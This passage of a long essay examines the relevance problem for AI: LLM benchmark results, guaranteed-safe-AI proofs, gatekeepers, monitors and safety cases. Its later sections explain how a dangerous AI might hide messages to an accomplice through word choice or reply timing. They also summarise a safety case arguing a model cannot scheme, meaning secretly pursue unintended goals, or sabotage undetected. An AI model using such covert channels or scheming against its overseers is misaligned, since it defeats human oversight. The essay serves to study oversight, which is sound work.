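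Oka tested 12 models, one of them in two versions, five times each. OpenAI's GPT-4o marked the answers out of 60. OpenAI's o3 had the highest average, 53.6, followed by GPT-4o itself with 47.0, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with 44.6 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 41.0. The best of the small open models scored 28, and several scored 10 or less.

The large gap between big and small models suggests that the ability improves as models get better. The exact scores mean little, because the test used only one story and GPT-4o graded its own answers as well as the other models'. The prompt also supplied the ten facts, so sorting them perfectly shows that a model can use a list, whereas the robot in Dennett's story has to think of the bomb itself.

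In *ProRAC*, Wu and Liu (2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 on puzzles about what is true after a series of actions, such as stacking blocks or delivering crates. Their method has the model work out the new state of every object after each action and answer the question only at the end. This often raised scores a great deal. On questions about the effects of actions in one group of puzzles, GPT-4o's score rose from 46% to 91%, and DeepSeek-V3's from 52% to 100%.

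The remaining mistakes were familiar. Sometimes a model changed the state of an object that the action hadn't touched, a mistake that frame axioms prevent. Sometimes it missed an indirect effect, such as the lower block becoming clear when the one on top is lifted off. It also overlooked conditions for an action or invented extra ones, as McCarthy's dunce did with the rowboat. Wu and Liu don't count how often each mistake occurred. Logicians solved the technical frame problem for programs that reason in logic, but a language model doesn't apply their default rule automatically, so it can make mistakes that the rule would prevent.

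ProRAC also made some results worse. In one group of puzzles about moving around a map, GPT-4o's score for describing the final state fell from 80% to 53%. Wu and Liu suspect that the long list of connections between places made it hard for the model to extract the relevant information.

Irrelevant details can do similar damage. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis. Such remarks lowered the score of o1-preview, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, by about 17 percentage points, and that of a small Microsoft model by about 65.

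All of these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and AI has improved so much since then that their scores are weak evidence about what current models can do. The tests still show what kinds of mistake are possible.

Theologitis and colleagues used newer models and a harder task. They built a program called R3Con to answer questions that depend on facts scattered across large collections of documents. Their example is Bram Stoker's *Dracula*, a novel of letters, diaries and newspaper reports. The question is how many people Dracula kills on his voyage to England and during his stay there. A newspaper reports an unidentified corpse tied to a ship's helm. This seems to be just a sad story until one reads in the captain's log that he plans to tie his hands to the wheel.

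R3Con has a language model summarise what each document contributes to the question, then write each summary again from scratch with the first summaries of all the other documents included in its input. In the second round, the model can identify the corpse as the captain's. The model then chooses a way to organise the information, such as a table of deaths, and fills it in. R3Con found all 13 victims, while nine rival systems failed to account for the deaths on the ship.

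The table gives results on two sets of questions, covering subjects such as finance, education and law. All the systems used the same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, except one competing system, which has its own.

| System | CorpusQA | Loong |
|---|---|---|
| R3Con | 70.6% | 37.4% |
| R3Con without the summaries | 52.6% | 24.0% |
| R3Con without the organising step | 63.2% | 33.0% |
| Best of the nine rivals | 50.8% | 29.0% |

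The summaries made the biggest difference, which supports the idea that relevance depends on the task and changes as one learns more. But much of the advantage may disappear with better models. Claude Code, a general-purpose programming agent with no special method for finding relevant facts, scored 70% on CorpusQA using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. It cost $1,625 to run, compared with $439 for R3Con.

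R3Con is an ordinary program based on a theory that Jaeger and colleagues believe no program can fully capture. It doesn't refute them, since they could say it captures only part of the process. But that part was enough for R3Con, which has no body or life to protect, to connect a corpse mentioned in a newspaper with a sentence in a ship's log. Dreyfus's requirement of a detailed artificial body therefore looks too strong, at least for tasks that people can do in writing. People have written a great deal about what matters to them, and a model can learn from that.

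### Finding what matters and missing nothing

Dreyfus quotes Fodor's 1983 remark that if someone asked why we should even suppose that a digital computer could simulate thinking that draws on a whole system of beliefs, "the answering silence would be deafening". Today the question would get answers, because language models connect remote subjects all the time. A computer had helped to make such a connection in mathematics even before language models became good at mathematics.

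In 2021 Alex Davies of the AI company DeepMind, the mathematicians Marc Lackenby and András Juhász, and others reported a link between two ways of studying knots. One assigns algebraic quantities to a knot, including a whole number called its signature. The other studies the geometry of the space around the knot. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it did far better than chance. They then found that three of the measurements affected its predictions most. Mathematicians had not known that these three had much to do with the signature.

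This is evidence against Fodor's pessimism about machines, though the researchers had chosen the measurements and the question. The mathematicians then combined the three measurements into one quantity, the slope, and conjectured that twice the signature differs from the slope by at most an amount that depends on the knot's volume. The conjecture held for several large collections of knots, but the mathematicians then constructed counterexamples. The theorem they proved includes another geometric quantity, which the conjecture had left out because it rarely matters much.

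So the network was very good at finding what mattered, but its success did not show that nothing else mattered. The mathematicians could settle the question because their proof covers every knot of the relevant kind. Someone who asks a language model to find all the facts that bear on a medical diagnosis or a lawsuit has no such proof. R3Con's scores depend on questions whose answers somebody already knew, but nobody has an answer key for a new question and so nobody can use one to check what the system missed.

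One can sometimes estimate how much a system missed with a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one system finds 40 relevant documents in an archive, and another, working independently, finds 30, of which 24 are also on the first list. The second system found 24 of the first system's 40 documents, or 60%, so it probably finds about 60% of all the relevant documents. If its 30 documents are 60% of the total, the total is about 50. Together the two systems found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46, so they probably missed about four.

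The estimate is too low if both systems tend to miss the same things, which is likely when they have learned from much the same text. Two chemists in 1890 who listed the places where matter might store energy would probably have written the same list. The calculation would then have put the number of omissions at zero, although both had left out the atomic nucleus.

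## What a safety proof over a fixed world model leaves unproved

Some AI safety researchers think estimates of what a system has missed are not enough when the system is powerful. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They want developers of powerful systems to provide quantitative guarantees of safety, ideally mathematical proofs.

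### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Their scheme has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states formally which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system satisfies the specification if the world behaves as the model describes, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

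A hot-water tank is simple enough to show the whole scheme at work. Suppose the tank holds 100 litres and has a 3-kilowatt heater, which can warm the water by at most 0.43 degrees a minute. Once a minute, a controller reads the thermometer. It switches the heater on if the water is below 40 °C and off otherwise. The specification is that the water never gets hotter than 45 °C, so that it can't scald anyone. If T is the temperature at one reading, the world model is that until the next reading

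temperature ≤ T + 0.43 if the heater is on

temperature ≤ T if the heater is off

Suppose the water starts below 40 °C. Whenever a reading is below 40 °C, the heater can raise the water to at most 40.43 °C before the next reading. Whenever a reading is 40 °C or more, the heater turns off and the water can't get hotter. The water therefore never exceeds 40.43 °C, and the controller satisfies the specification. The proof covers any length of time and any pattern of hot-water use.

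Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe system partly by what its world model contains. The model should cover "all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment" that are relevant to the specification, and should err on the side of caution where feasible. They also say that it need not be a complete model of the world, which is consistent, since it can leave out whatever is irrelevant to the specification. But the designer has to know what is relevant, so the relevance problem comes up again.

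In an appendix, they restate the definition in mathematical terms. A policy π is a rule by which the AI system chooses its actions. A world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what the system will observe and which state will come next. A specification ψ gives each combination of policy and model a number between 0 and 1, and the verifier calculates or estimates

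ψ(π, m)

The system qualifies if the result is in an acceptable range. The verifier uses only the policy and the model, not the real tank. So nothing in the appendix expresses the requirement that the model cover everything relevant. Adding another line of mathematics wouldn't fix this, because the requirement is about how the model compares with the world.

The model returns a set of distributions because sometimes nobody knows how likely the possible outcomes are, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. For example, the designer of the tank doesn't need to know how often people take showers, because the proof holds however often they do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way, by allowing a range of behaviours and checking the specification for each. But every distribution in the set is over the same list of states. If the states are water temperatures,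 no set of distributions over them can represent the possibility that something is living in the tank.

### What the proof establishes

The guarantee is a conditional: if the model is adequate, the system satisfies the specification. Someone who wants to conclude that the real tank is safe needs a proof, a claim of adequacy and a judgement about the specification:

- The controller satisfies the specification in the model. (The verifier proves this.)
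- The model allows everything the real tank can do that bears on the specification.
- Anything that satisfies the specification is safe enough.

The claim that the model is adequate is empirical and includes a closure assumption, in this case that nothing except the heater warms the water. The argument that nobody can certify a list of relevant facts in advance applies to this claim, because what can warm the water depends on causal connections in the world, and people's evidence about those falls short of proof.

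The argument from isotropy does not apply to the proof itself, because nobody can refute the proof by discovering a new fact about plumbing. If a plumber connects a solar panel to the tank, every step of the proof remains valid, but its world model no longer describes the tank.

The evidence that the model is adequate can still be very good. An inspector can trace the pipes, test the thermometer and record the temperature for a year. But the guarantee about the real tank is only as reliable as this evidence, however rigorous the proof is.

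### Missing causes and missing harms

The solar panel is a missing cause, something outside the model that affects a quantity in it. On a hot day it might heat the water to 70 °C and violate the specification.

A model can also leave out a kind of harm entirely. Legionella bacteria multiply in water between about 20 and 45 °C, and people who breathe in droplets from a contaminated shower can die of pneumonia. Microbiologists identified the bacteria only after an outbreak at an American Legion convention in Philadelphia in 1976. An engineer in 1970 could have proved that the tank satisfied its specification, and the real tank might have satisfied it for decades while making people ill. The specification could not have covered the bacteria, because the model had no variable for them. The specification would even have ruled out the usual remedy, which is to store the water at about 60 °C and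 mix it with cold water before it reaches the tap.

This difference matters for one of the safeguards that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend, which is to monitor a running system for signs that the world model is wrong and keep a trustworthy backup ready to take over. A monitor could detect the solar panel, because the thermometer would show the water warming while the heater was off. It would not detect the bacteria, because every reading would match the model. To discover that kind of harm, somebody has to look outside the model, for example at hospital records, and connect the illness with the tank.

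A monitor may also detect too late that the model is missing a cause. A tank warms up slowly enough for a backup to act, but some failures take less than a second.

### How good a world model can be

Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked as intended.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. The assumptions about the world are implicit in the system and its training data |
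| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody understands |
| 2 | A machine-learned source of causal models, tested by whether it takes scientists' own models seriously enough |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None. The specification holds in every possible world |

The test at level 2 can reveal that a model omits something scientists already know about. In 1970, neither this test nor an expert audit at level 3 would have revealed the bacteria.

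Level 4 replaces the experts' judgement with physics, which greatly improves the answers to questions about heat. But Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough for safety. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws alone and that have to be learned by observation.

A guarantee at level 5 needs no closure assumption, but it covers much less. Without a world model, one can verify only how a system's outputs depend on its inputs. One could prove that the controller's program outputs the command "off" whenever its input is 40 or more, but this wouldn't establish how hot the water is.

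Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that the world may be too complex for anyone to model accurately enough. They reply that a guarantee can take the model's uncertainty into account. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the proof covers n steps, the system satisfies the specification with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

Suppose ε is one in 10,000 and each step takes a minute. The guaranteed probability is 99% after 100 minutes but only 36% after a week. These are lower limits, since an error in the model need not cause a violation.

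The calculation is only as accurate as the value of ε, which has to allow for causes nobody has thought of. A long record of surprises in similar systems might support an estimate of ε. The formula doesn't account for a harm that the specification omits, because it gives the probability of satisfying the specification, and the contaminated tank satisfies it.

They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument has some force for deliberate harm. But a planner can choose one route that it understands well, whereas someone certifying safety has to rule out every route to harm. Harm can also happen without a plan, as the bacteria show.

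The best reply from proponents of safety proofs is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. The equations for the tank treat the heater as the only source of heat, so an inspector who reads them may well think to ask about solar panels. Reading them is much less likely to make anyone think of bacteria.

### Has the problem only moved?

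Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the popular software-testing tool Hypothesis, criticises the scheme in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*: "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Instead of arguing directly that their AI is safe, developers would have to convince people that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer them to spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't.

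The guarantee is conditional, which supports the claim that the problem has moved. Moving it is still useful, because the proof about the tank removes the worry that an unusual series of readings could lead the controller to overheat the water, and people can then concentrate on the plumbing. A threat model is also a list of things that might matter, and one written in 1970 would have left out the bacteria too, so the relevance argument gives no reason to prefer threat modelling to proof. The choice depends on which prevents more harm for the same effort.

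Hatfield-Dodds's other objections don't depend on relevance. One is that even a small AI model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. This would be a problem even with a perfect world model. Another is that conventional software, which is easier to verify, is unlikely to match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so people will keep using unverified AI.

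Relevance is central to Hatfield-Dodds's example of machines that make DNA. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had proposed requiring such machines to prove that their products are safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds thinks proving this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He says researchers recently found a previously unknown kind of RNA in the human gut and have little idea what it does. Nobody could have included its effects in a model before its discovery.

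Dalrymple and colleagues sometimes propose a more modest guarantee, that a machine provably cannot make certain pathogens. This might require little more than a list of forbidden sequences. Elsewhere they describe an AI system that would verify that the risk of harmful uses of any given sequence is below a set limit, which requires a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. The modest guarantee is more achievable because it rules out less, and a machine that satisfied it could still make a dangerous virus that wasn't on the list.

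Other critics doubt the scheme because of how little engineers have managed to verify so far. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to look for errors in its landing software, but they did not prove that the landing would succeed. About half of all missions to Mars have failed. Biology is even harder to model. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell, but predicting the effects of a new virus might require simulating a human body for years.

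These objections are mainly about practical limits, and they will weaken as computers, measurements and AI improve. The relevance problem would remain even for someone with Hayes's magic computer. The same critics raise it when they ask how anyone could prove that a chatbot's answer won't misinform people. The user might post the answer online, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, so the designers don't know whose minds to include in the model.

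### Two impossibility results from 2026

Two recent papers argue that there are mathematical limits to certifying AI. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, proves a theorem about verifiers with a "restricted observational vocabulary". The theorem concerns the inputs to a program, although the phrase suggests a world model with too few variables.

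The theorem assumes that a program takes whole numbers as inputs and is safe only if it responds acceptably to every one of them. It also assumes that the verifier's verdict depends only on the program's responses to a fixed set of inputs, which omits at least one number. Under these assumptions, someone could make at least one safe program unsafe without changing the verdict.

To prove this, suppose the verifier checks a program's responses only to inputs up to 1,000. If we change a safe program's response to 1,001 to an unacceptable one and leave all its other responses alone, the program becomes unsafe. The verifier can't detect the change, because the responses it checks are exactly the same as before.

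Gumbau Mezquita also proves a version for verifiers that check a different finite set of inputs each time the program changes. If such a verifier passes every program whose observed responses are all correct, a program could keep changing in a way that passes every time but is always unsafe.

These results are correct, but they assume that the verifier sees only responses. Gumbau Mezquita argues that any verifier that finishes in finite time must be limited in this way, because it can't inspect infinitely many inputs. That doesn't follow, because a verifier can read the program instead. Anyone who sees that a program doubles whatever whole number it receives can prove that the result is always even without running it.

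Rice's theorem implies that no method can decide for every possible program whether it will behave safely. But developers don't need such a method. They can refuse to use any system they haven't proved safe, although this means rejecting some that are safe.

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no verification procedure can have all of these properties:

- It never passes an unsafe system.
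- It never rejects a safe one.
- It finishes in a reasonable time.

One part of the argument is that checking a neural network exactly can take impractically long. Another part assumes that safety depends on so many inputs that no finite set of tests can distinguish every safe system from every unsafe one.

In Agarwal's example, a system receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold. It counts as safe if the threshold is at most 0.05. A safe system with a threshold of 0.04 and an unsafe one with a threshold of 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so tests on other inputs can't distinguish them. But anyone who can look up the threshold can distinguish them, so this part of the argument also applies only to verifiers that rely on tests.

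Agarwal accepts that developers can obtain guarantees for a limited range of inputs. In a small experiment, a verifier proved that a neural network met its requirement on 49% of the region where the requirement applied, but could not prove it for 64% or more. Agarwal adds that verification is easier than making sure the limited range covers the inputs the system will actually meet. Assuming that it does is another closure assumption, and the theorems don't explain why it is hard to justify.

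The papers' theorems are about checking a program against a specification, whereas the philosophical argument about relevance is about checking a model against the world. Even a verifier that answered every question about programs correctly would give no information about bacteria in the tank. The theorems also show only that an unsafe system could pass, not that any particular system is unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita says it is an empirical question whether a deployed system ever fails in this way.

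### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding a £59 million attempt to put these ideas into practice, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple led the programme for almost three years and is now its technical adviser. ARIA (2026) reported in April that Nora Ammann had taken over as its leader.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers". It changed the plan in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI companies' models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA therefore cancelled a project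 to develop specialised AI and moved £18 million into tools for modelling and proof. It later dropped a planned funding round for physical applications and made cybersecurity the programme's first priority.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists some of the theoretical projects as closed and others as active, and invites further applications for cybersecurity work.

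ARIA didn't give the relevance problem as a reason for the change, but concentrating on software does make the problem easier. Engineers design a computer to have a definite set of states, so they can describe what a program does far more completely than anyone can describe an economy. Ammann mentions seL4, the verified core of an operating system, which withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. By contrast, an ARIA-funded team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry as part of its work on models of the medicine supply chain. For subjects such as epidemics and the climate, Ammann suggests that the goal may have to shift from showing that a model is correct to showing that it is consistent.

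Ammann also recognises that as proofs become easier to produce, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme is therefore funding tools for finding hidden assumptions and cases missing from a specification. Anyone relying on someone else's proof also needs a reason to believe that it is about the system they are using.

Even proofs about software involve assumptions about the physical world. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware, and cite work on Rowhammer, an effect in which repeatedly reading one row of cells on some memory chips can change the data in neighbouring rows. A proof about a program normally assumes, as a frame axiom, that reading one part of the memory leaves the rest unchanged, which is false on those chips.

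## Whether cautious modelling can cover what a model leaves out

People who work on safety proofs know that their models leave things out. Nora Ammann defended the approach in early 2025, before she took over ARIA's programme, and one of her central points was that a model can be true without being exact. A model that puts a tank's temperature below 50 degrees is true of a tank at 31 degrees and of one at 44.

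A cautious model is a sound overapproximation, which means it allows every behaviour the real system can show, and usually many others. If everything the model allows is safe, so is everything the real system does. A designer who is unsure about something can therefore widen the range of possibilities instead of guessing. A model that allowed any temperature would still be sound, but nobody could prove anything useful with it.

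### What a margin covers

Suppose an AI system controls the heater on a tank of chemicals in a factory. Let T be how many degrees warmer the tank is than the room. Between one reading and the next, the tank loses a fifth of this extra warmth, the heater adds at most 7 degrees, and disturbances such as sunlight add at most 2. So

next T ≤ 0.8 × T + 7 + 2

If T is 45, the next reading is at most 36 + 7 + 2 = 45. So a tank that starts at or below 45 never goes above it, whatever the AI does with the heater. If the specification requires T to stay below 50, there are 5 degrees to spare.

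Now add a heat source that nobody listed, which contributes up to h degrees between readings. The tank gets warmer, but a warmer tank also loses more heat, so the temperature levels off. The highest value it can approach, B, satisfies

B = 0.8 × B + 9 + h, which gives B = 45 + 5h

The tank stays below 50 as long as h is below 1. The unlisted heat could come from a steam pipe, a slow chemical reaction or something unknown to engineers. The designer needs only a limit on the total heat from unlisted sources, not a complete list of sources. This protection reduces performance somewhat, since without the margin the designer could have installed a heater that adds almost 8 degrees instead of 7.

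The margin doesn't account for a harm missing from the model, like the bacteria in the hot-water tank. Suppose that heating the chemicals releases an unknown toxic vapour, even at temperatures the specification allows. A larger margin might happen to help, because cooler liquids evaporate more slowly, but nobody could work out how large to make it without knowing about the vapour.

The 2-degree limit on disturbances is also an empirical claim. If the designer took it from a year of readings, the proof depends on the coming years being like that one.

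Ammann applies the same idea to viruses. Predicting exactly how ill a virus will make someone is hopeless, but guaranteeing that it can't infect people might only require checking whether any of its proteins can get it into a human cell. For a virus with 10 proteins and 3,000 proteins on the surface of human cells, that means checking 30,000 pairs. Ammann accepts that, because the test is cautious, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

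Some well-known microbes show what such a test would have to allow for. HIV normally enters a cell by attaching to two different surface proteins, so a test that only checked whether attaching to a single protein was enough for entry could miss it. A more cautious test would reject any virus that attached to either protein, but it would also reject more harmless ones. Diphtheria is a harder case because the bacteria that cause it make their toxin only if a virus has carried the toxin gene into them. That virus infects bacteria and not human cells, so it would pass even the more cautious test. People would still die of diphtheria, even though the guarantee that the virus doesn't infect people was true.

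Hatfield-Dodds thinks it absurd to expect sound overapproximations tight enough to be useful. The tank is a counterexample, but the claim is reasonable for human beings. Another critic asked Ammann how anyone would overapproximate human psychology. A model that allowed every way a person might react to a conversation would be sound, but almost no conversation would be provably safe in it. Ammann recommends the method for things like electrical grids and supply chains, where the science is better and no single person's choices matter much, and doesn't propose using it for chatbots.

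### Letting only some outputs through

Designers can limit what an AI system affects instead of modelling more of the world. A gatekeeper is a simple program that checks the system's outputs and lets only those that pass reach the outside world. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, researchers call a similar device a shield, which replaces unsafe actions with safe ones.

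Suppose the factory installs a more powerful heater. The tank is at 44, and the AI selects 14 degrees of heating. The next reading could be 35.2 + 14 + 2 = 51.2, so the shield limits the heating to 12, which keeps the tank below 50. The designer needs to verify only the shield, however complicated the AI is.

Omohundro proposes a gatekeeper that checks proofs. The AI may use any method to solve a problem, but it has to supply a proof that its solution meets the specification. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so the gatekeeper can be small. This answers Hatfield-Dodds's objection that an AI model with billions of parameters is too big to verify, because nobody has to verify the model itself.

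Omohundro also says that Hatfield-Dodds misunderstood the proposal about machines that make DNA. Under the proposal, a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and each machine would provably make only those. Omohundro and Tegmark did not expect a machine to work out which sequences are safe for people.

A list of permitted sequences protects against ignorance much better than a list of forbidden ones. If the board has never heard of a dangerous virus, it would get past a forbidden list but not a permitted one. Under a permitted list, failing to think of something means losing a useful product rather than causing a disaster. In that respect, the gatekeeper makes the machine's output something like a game of chess, where the rules determine what can happen.

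How much a list of approved sequences would reduce the machine's usefulness depends on how much of its value lies in making new things. There are 4^20, or about 1.1 trillion, possible sequences of 20 DNA letters, so a list of a million would permit about one in a million of them. That may suit a factory that makes the same few medicines every day. A research laboratory would have to keep asking the board to add sequences, and each request would raise the question of safety again.

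The board also has to be right about what it permits, and things that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. In 2002 Jeronimo Cello, Aniko Paul and Eckard Wimmer announced that they had made infectious poliovirus starting from short pieces of DNA bought by mail order. A board that examined each piece separately could have approved them all. So the list limits what the machine can make, but not what people can do with the products. The guarantee also assumes that nobody tampers with the machine. Omohundro recognises this, and says that protecting against physical attacks requires a model of the device and of the attacker.

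Ammann describes a stricter way to limit what an AI can do. A dangerous AI might use its choice of words to manipulate its users or hide a message to an accomplice. Designers could prevent this by asking only questions with a single correct answer and requiring a proof that the answer is correct and unique. If the question is which two prime numbers multiply to 91, the AI can answer 7 and 13 or decline, so it conveys at most one bit of information beyond what the question already determined.

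That calculation counts only the content of the answer. If the AI can also choose when to reply, and an accomplice can distinguish a thousand different delays, each reply could carry about ten more bits. A gatekeeper can prevent this by releasing every reply after the same delay, but only if someone has realised that timing can carry information.

These restrictions limit what the approach can achieve. Hatfield-Dodds complains that its advocates cite closed, well-understood tasks to argue that guarantees are feasible, but powerful general AI to argue that they are needed. Ammann replies that many narrow applications could add up to something broad, and that making critical software secure would be valuable even if nothing else worked. That seems true of software, but the approach still excludes most of what people want from AI, including advice and research on subjects nobody understands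 well. People who want those things may use a system without a gatekeeper.

### Monitors and short horizons

Ammann's defence also relies on monitoring the system while it runs. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this is an excellent idea, but argues that monitoring would be pointless if anyone really had a guarantee.

This would be a fair objection to an unconditional guarantee. The guarantee about the tank has a condition, that disturbances never add more than 2 degrees between readings, and a monitor can test that condition. After each reading, it calculates

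next T − 0.8 × T − heat from the heater

As long as the result is 2 or less, the tank can't go above 45, whatever is happening inside it. If the result is more than 2, something has broken the assumption, and a backup can switch off the heater until somebody finds out what.

Suppose the tank is at 45 with the heater at full power, and an unlisted source adds 3 degrees on top of the usual 2. The next reading is 48. If nobody reacts, the one after that could be 0.8 × 48 + 7 + 5 = 50.4, which violates the specification. If the backup switches the heater off, that reading is at most 0.8 × 48 + 5 = 43.4, and the tank goes on cooling. With the monitor, the tank can withstand any unlisted source that adds less than 5 degrees between readings, compared with less than 1 degree without it. A source that added 6 degrees would take the tank to 51 before the monitor could detect it.

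A monitor can also be useful where nobody has proved how accurate a model is. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulator. The soft rubber on the bat was the hardest thing to simulate, and the engineers settled for a simplified version with three extra springs. They had no certified limit on the error, but a monitor could compare the ball's real path with the predicted one and hand over to a simpler controller if the two differed too much.

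Designers can also limit how long a guarantee has to last. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or goes into a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. If the tank starts at 45, then after n readings T is at most

45 + 5h × (1 − 0.8^n)

A shorter guarantee can therefore tolerate more unlisted heat, even without a monitor.

| Readings the guarantee covers | Unlisted heat per reading must be below |
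|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 degrees |
| 2 | 2.8 degrees |
| 3 | 2.0 degrees |
| 10 | 1.1 degrees |
| No limit | 1 degree |

Ammann recommends a design in which a sophisticated controller runs the system and a simple, trusted one serves as backup. The design works by checking, a couple of steps ahead, that the trusted controller could still bring the system back to safety, and switching to it before that stops being true. This removes the need to prove that the sophisticated controller is safe in the long run.

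These methods depend on the system having a safe state to return to, as the tank does when its heater is switched off. An aircraft in flight can't be made safe by switching off its engines. Some harms are also slow, so a system can pass every short check while damage accumulates, as metal fatigue did in the Comet airliners.

A thermometer would detect neither the vapour nor the bacteria. A designer could add a detector for unusual gases, or have a doctor examine the workers every year. Broad checks like these are probably the best protection against overlooking harms, but each is still a guess about where harm would show up.

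### Safety cases

If the claim that a model is adequate can be well supported but never proved, developers can openly treat it as an argument that new evidence might overturn. Developers in industries such as nuclear power already do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. A safety case can include a mathematical proof.

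Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, want each step of an assurance argument to be deductive wherever possible, because this exposes gaps. In their example, engineers conclude that a testing process is sound because the procedure and the method of judging results are sound, and the software they tested is the software that will run. The conclusion follows only if nothing else could undermine the tests, so Bloomfield and Rushby make this a separate claim that needs its own evidence. Similarly, when an argument works through a list of hazards, they ask for evidence that the list is complete. In an unfinished case, a claim labelled "something missing here" can mark a gap until somebody fills it.

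This makes the closure assumption visible, so a reviewer can challenge it. Bloomfield and Rushby use the term "defeater" for a reason to doubt the argument, such as the red lamp in Pollock's example.

They also recommend asking whether the evidence would have been any different if the claim were false. One measure they describe, which John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim devised, compares the probability of the evidence e if the claim c is true with its probability if c is false:

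(P(e given c) − P(e given not c)) ÷ (P(e given c) + P(e given not c))

The result is close to 1 for strong evidence, 0 for useless evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose the claim is that the model of the tank omits nothing dangerous, and the evidence is a year without unexpected thermometer readings. Suppose also that such a year is certain if the claim is true. The table uses invented probabilities to show how strong this evidence is against each of three possible omissions.

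| What the model might omit | Chance of a quiet year if it does | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A heat source that would show up in nine years out of ten | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| A heat source that would show up in one year out of ten | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| The toxic vapour | 1 | 0 |

A quiet year is good evidence against common disturbances, poor evidence against rare ones and no evidence about the vapour. Bloomfield and Rushby generally prefer rough judgements to numbers like these, but those would lead to the same order.

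Bloomfield and Rushby require a finished safety case to be indefeasible. The engineers must have dealt with every doubt they identified, and no credible doubt that would change the conclusion may remain. Known doubts can stay if somebody has examined them and consciously accepted the risk. But a case fails the standard when "there may be doubts that we do not know about". If the relevance argument is correct, there may always be such doubts about a claim about the world, so on a literal reading no safety case could pass. A more workable reading emphasizes the word "credible" and the demand for a comprehensive search. It requires engineers to look hard for doubts, with help from outsiders, and to answer the ones they find. Engineers can meet that standard, but meeting it doesn't guarantee that nobody will find another doubt.

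Even this weaker standard is hard to meet for AI. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to an earlier sketch of a safety case about misuse of AI for cyberattacks. One claim in the sketch is that monitoring detects every new kind of attack within a day, and there is a defeater against the evidence for it. The method requires somebody to refute the defeater, change the system, or accept the remaining risk. If the defeater is serious and none of these is possible, the case has failed. The sketch doesn't settle which of these would happen.

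Google DeepMind published a fuller case in 2025, arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. DeepMind argued that the model would need to be as good as the best humans at avoiding detection and to understand its own situation, and tests suggested that it fell short. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports what six outside reviewers found after spending about a day a week on the case for three months.

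They looked for ways to cause severe harm that don't require great skill at avoiding detection. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, costing the firm over $460 million. These accidents show that a single change can get past ordinary controls and do enormous damage. They don't show that overseers would miss deliberate sabotage, though a saboteur could presumably make a change that looked just as innocent.

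The reviewers also found no description of the setting in which the model would be used. Google DeepMind's case covered "internal deployment", but the reviewers couldn't tell whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Gmail. The company's safety framework had separate categories for human misuse and AI misalignment, and left out harm from the two together. The reviewers judged that the tests only weakly supported the claim that the model lacked the relevant abilities in real use. They also couldn't tell whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research.

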